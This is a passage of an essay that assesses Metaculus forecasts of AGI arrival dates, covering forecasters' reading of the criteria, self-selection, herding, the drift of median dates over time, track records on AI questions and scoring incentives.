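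Without such an experiment, the evidence is patchy. The commenter who worried about refusals had clearly read the Turing test item. A bettor on a related market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. The lists of "key factors" that users vote on suggest that others read the questions more loosely. In October 2025, Anthony's page showed a Chinese war with Taiwan at the top of the weak question's list, with 27 votes, and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna with 22. Nothing on the list concerned the SAT, the Atari game or the Turing test. The strong question's list, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, also had a Taiwan war at the top, with 84 votes, followed by strong American regulation with 52. None of the visible factors mentioned robots. But a war that cut off the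 supply of chips would delay every item, so somebody who followed the criteria exactly could also vote for it.

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the Atari game in under half an hour, much faster than the weak question requires. In November 2025 its 62 forecasters expected this by April 2026, about a year and a half before the weak question's date. Forecasters on the weak question might have allowed the extra time for its other conditions, or because AGI sounds harder than a video game, so the gap doesn't show whether they read the criteria carefully.

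Changes in the dates are more informative. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date on the weak AGI question moved eight months later, although the forecasters FutureSearch tracked moved their AGI dates earlier in the first months of 2026. The shift to a later date is hard to explain if Metaculus users were reporting their general mood about AI, and easier to explain if they had noticed that the remaining criteria were still unmet.

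Another pair of forecasts suggests the opposite. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in the autumn 2026 figures the median was 28.1. Added to the weak question's median of September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the strong question. Taken at face value, these medians imply that forecasters expect superintelligence before a machine that can pass a long Turing test and build a model car. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence almost three years before the strong question's date. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the strong one. A superintelligence might also exist for a while before anyone gave it the robotic hardware and parts to build the car. But a simpler explanation is that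 many people answering the superintelligence question imagine a more capable "weak AGI" than one that only just meets the weak question's criteria, which include exploring 24 rooms of an Atari game.

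## How far to trust these forecasters on a question this long

Even with well-chosen criteria, the forecast date is useful only if the forecasters have good judgement. Anyone can sign up to Metaculus, and a question about AGI is likely to attract people who are excited about AI and expect it soon. They can see the crowd's forecast before making their own, and they read the same news. Nobody knows how good they are at this kind of question, because neither AGI question has resolved.

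### Who chooses to forecast

One way to check for self-selection is to ask people chosen by someone else the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and forecast for four months. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on near-term political and economic events. About 33 of them gave dates for "advanced AI". 80,000 Hours gives the year by which they saw a 25% chance of it as 2048 in its text and 2047 in its summary table.

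The tournament's definition differs slightly from Metaculus's, although 80,000 Hours describes them as the same. The tournament kept the strong question's Turing test, exam questions and programming problems, but replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* ranks the tournament's definition as harder to meet than the weak question's and easier than the strong question's. This makes the disagreement bigger than it first looks. When the tournament ended, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one, so Metaculus users would presumably have put the tournament's system somewhere in between. The superforecasters' median was 2060, 20 to 32 years later.

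The tournament's experts were much closer to Metaculus, with a median of 2046 both for the two dozen who answered and for the nine among them who specialised in AI. The superforecasters' other answers also give some reason for doubt. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100.

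Samotsvety (2023) published forecasts from eight of its members. The dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. That average is almost the same as the strong question's median three months earlier, although the group's definition required only a hard Turing test. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, given the team's record. But Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part, and two groups of volunteers can easily share a bias.

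The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The strong question's median was about 2033 at the time, but LEAP's definition of AGI is much harder to meet. It requires a commercial product that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

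LEAP's dates also apply only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That happens in about 2057, halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% dates, so comparing LEAP's 2050 date with a Metaculus median understates the gap by several years. The two forecasts also define AGI differently, so Metaculus users' enthusiasm doesn't explain the whole gap.

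To tell which forecasters are biased, we have to compare their forecasts with what happened, because differences between their dates don't show it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this comparison for the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors, expecting too little progress. AI experts also expected too little but did better, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would need until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, but AI seems to have solved one in September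 2026.

Todd set out to score superforecasters, AI researchers, AI chief executives and himself, but not Metaculus. The results still matter here because the superforecasters were less accurate about AI than the experts, who have an obvious interest in the subject. That is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' later dates as the unbiased standard.

This doesn't prove that the earlier Metaculus dates are right. Todd chose the examples, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. Some benchmark forecasts were accurate too. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual figure was 40.7%, although the forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. People who expect very fast progress also make mistakes. In *Grading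 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The Metaculus medians fall in the wide gap between that scenario and the superforecasters' forecasts.

### Herding and hype

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Community Prediction is so much better than most individuals that a user could earn decent scores by copying it. Metaculus therefore hides it for an initial period on many tournament questions, but shows it on the AGI questions. If many users copy it, the 1,900 forecasts represent far fewer than 1,900 independent opinions. The weighting rule makes this worse, because it gives a recent copy more weight than an older forecast that someone thought about.

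Herding seems to be a modest problem on short questions. If later forecasters mostly copied the crowd, forecasts would bunch together as more people joined. A check of Metaculus yes-or-no questions lasting less than a year found no such bunching. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points after four people had forecast and 21 after 32. Users did choose the exact median suspiciously often, so some copying goes on. The temptation to copy is probably greater on an AGI question, where an independent forecast takes much more work.

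Critics who blame hype say the forecast jumps whenever AI is in the news. Probability theory offers a partial test. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 but expects to say 50% next year, she already has reason to say 50% now. If good news would take her to 60% and bad news to 20%, a forecast of 40% makes sense only if she thinks the two equally likely. Her probability can still move a long way, but she should not be able to predict the direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* accepts this rule and concludes that anyone who can guess their next revision should make it now.

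A median date doesn't follow the same rule. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, her median is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years, away. After a year without AGI, it is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Her probability for a fixed deadline does follow the rule. She starts with a 65% chance of AGI within ten years. After a year without it, she gives 61% for the same deadline, but there was also a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that year and raise the figure to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 65%.

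Sarma and colleagues report, based on limited data, that people have tended to put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. The old joke that AGI is always 20 years away is less damning than it sounds, because a forecaster who saw a constant 3.4% chance of AGI each year would always give a median of about 20 years.

The passage of time can push the median later even if the yearly chance of AGI is not constant. If a forecaster gave probability q to a period that has now passed without AGI, her new median is the date at which her old cumulative probability reached 50% + q/2. In January 2025, forecasters on the weak question gave a 25% chance that it would resolve to a date before 10 September 2025. No system had qualified by the end of October, so without other revisions their median would have moved to the date at which the January curve reached 62.5%. That date is between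 December 2026 and October 2029, probably around the end of 2027. The actual median was 17 October 2027, so the passage of time can explain the whole ten-month move, even if forecasters kept some probability on past dates in case of a late ruling.

A constant yearly chance of AGI explains less of the movement on the strong question, whose 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later between February 2025 and February 2026. If the yearly chance were constant, a year without AGI would move both dates one year later. The rest of the shift must come from forecasters changing their views or from a change in who was forecasting.

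Time passing without AGI can only push a median later, so the fall from 2020 to 2024 must have come from something else. A median 50 years away corresponds to a constant chance of about 1.4% a year, and a median five years away to about 13%. Much of the fall was a response to real news. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, one of the strong question's four items, when the benchmark came out in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so anyone who had expected that to take decades had to shorten their forecast. ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 is less clearly real news, because it drew enormous attention to abilities that OpenAI's existing models largely had already. Samotsvety's forecasters also shortened their timelines that winter. They had spent time with the newest systems, but they also mentioned Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI.

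A long run of changes in one direction can be a sign that forecasters are reacting too little to news and adjusting gradually. If they were overreacting, they would have to reverse some of their changes later, so their forecasts would swing back and forth. The fall from 2020 to 2024 looks more like underreaction, and copying the crowd would also slow people's reactions.

The reversals since then fit overreaction better, but their timing doesn't fit a crowd that chases headlines. In the first months of 2026, the individuals in the FutureSearch chart were already moving their forecasts earlier, but the strong median did not follow until after June. It then fell by nearly three years before December. Some of that drop may be an overreaction, since much of the autumn's biggest news was about mathematics, which has little direct bearing on whether a robot can build a model car. But a forecaster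 could reasonably expect AI that good at research to speed up robotics.

The published medians cannot settle how far to trust these forecasters. AI progress since 2020 is a single run of events, and if it kept surprising them, even ideal forecasters would have revised their forecasts in the same direction several times. Individual forecasting histories would at least distinguish people changing their minds from changes in who is forecasting. A commenter on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* says that Metaculus gives user-level data to researchers who ask.

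### The missing track record

The closest thing to a track record is how Metaculus did on other questions about AI. A July 2021 analysis covered all 259 then on the site, using the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. Forecasters seemed to expect slightly too much progress. On 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the typical forecast implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. Questions that ask when something will happen are more like the AGI questions, but only seven of 41 had resolved, and events that happen early resolve first. Of the five events that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to happen by July 2021, two had happened.

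The worst result was overconfidence. On 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than forecast eight times and slower eight times. But only two answers fell within the middle half of the forecast, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly about once in 500 tries. The sample is small, but it gives reason to suspect that the middle half on the AGI questions is too narrow.

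In 2023, Metaculus published a study of its AI forecasts in reply to a claim that they were close to chance. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 71% would score about 0.206. On 88 questions with a number or date as the answer, Metaculus averaged the same kind of score over every possible threshold. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range.

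That is clearly better than guessing, but a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability is easy to beat. The questions also covered export bans, company funding and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus accepts that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any one.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 111 questions with prize money that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto scored a Metaculus aggregate that gives more weight to people with good records, rather than the Community Prediction. The aggregate underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than one that spread probability evenly over the possible outcomes. When a forecast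 was too optimistic, the result fell in the bottom tenth of the predicted range more often than between there and the median.

Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy was worse about two years ahead than within a year, but the first forecasts on the strong question were for 50 years ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* covers slightly longer periods, with 798 Metaculus questions and 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and judge their own predictions. Only 1,369 of the PredictionBook forecasts were for more than five years ahead. These were the most accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.140 against 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year, probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. But niplav found in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* that forecasts on any single question improve as the answer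 gets closer.

On both sites, forecasters overestimated the chance that events would happen, and this bias seemed to grow with the length of the forecast. The AGI dates are probably too early if these questions are like other long questions, but probably too late if they are like questions about AI benchmarks, where Prieto and Todd both found that forecasts were too low. Nobody has a good way to decide which bias matters more, so there is no simple correction to the median.

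Good calibration on short questions doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust forecasts of AGI. Calibration is averaged over many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but AGI will arrive at most once. Forecasters on short political questions can also use how often similar events happened before, and AGI has no such history. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well elsewhere keep producing forecasts that are too slow. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If their skill carried over so badly to a question spanning a few months, it is hard to be confident in their forecasts on one spanning decades.

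Knowledge of AI is not an obvious substitute. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. They see no evidence showing how much weight to give each kind of expertise.

Forecasters can't easily improve through practice either. Someone who makes a hundred ten-year forecasts today won't learn from the results until 2036, and by then a single shock, such as a pandemic, may have spoiled many of the forecasts at once.

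The scoring system gives forecasters little reward for effort on very long questions. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole scheduled life of a question, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. This prevents people from gaming questions that can resolve early in only one direction, but it shrinks the scores on very long ones. On the weak question, somebody who joined in December 2026 and held a score of 100 until it resolved in September 2027 would receive about 0.4 points, because those nine months would be averaged over a scheduled 180 years. If the question stayed open for decades, they would receive nothing until it resolved.

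Reporting their true beliefs is still the best strategy for forecasters, because shrinking every possible score by the same factor does not change which forecast is best. But spending an afternoon on research brings almost no more reward than copying the crowd. Metaculus says that its users also want to be right, to learn about the world and to contribute to a public resource. Those motives do not depend on points and probably explain most of the careful work on the AGI questions.

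The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring to deal with the long wait for answers. This method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It produces scores within months, but it rewards agreement with people whose skill on long-range questions is just as uncertain.
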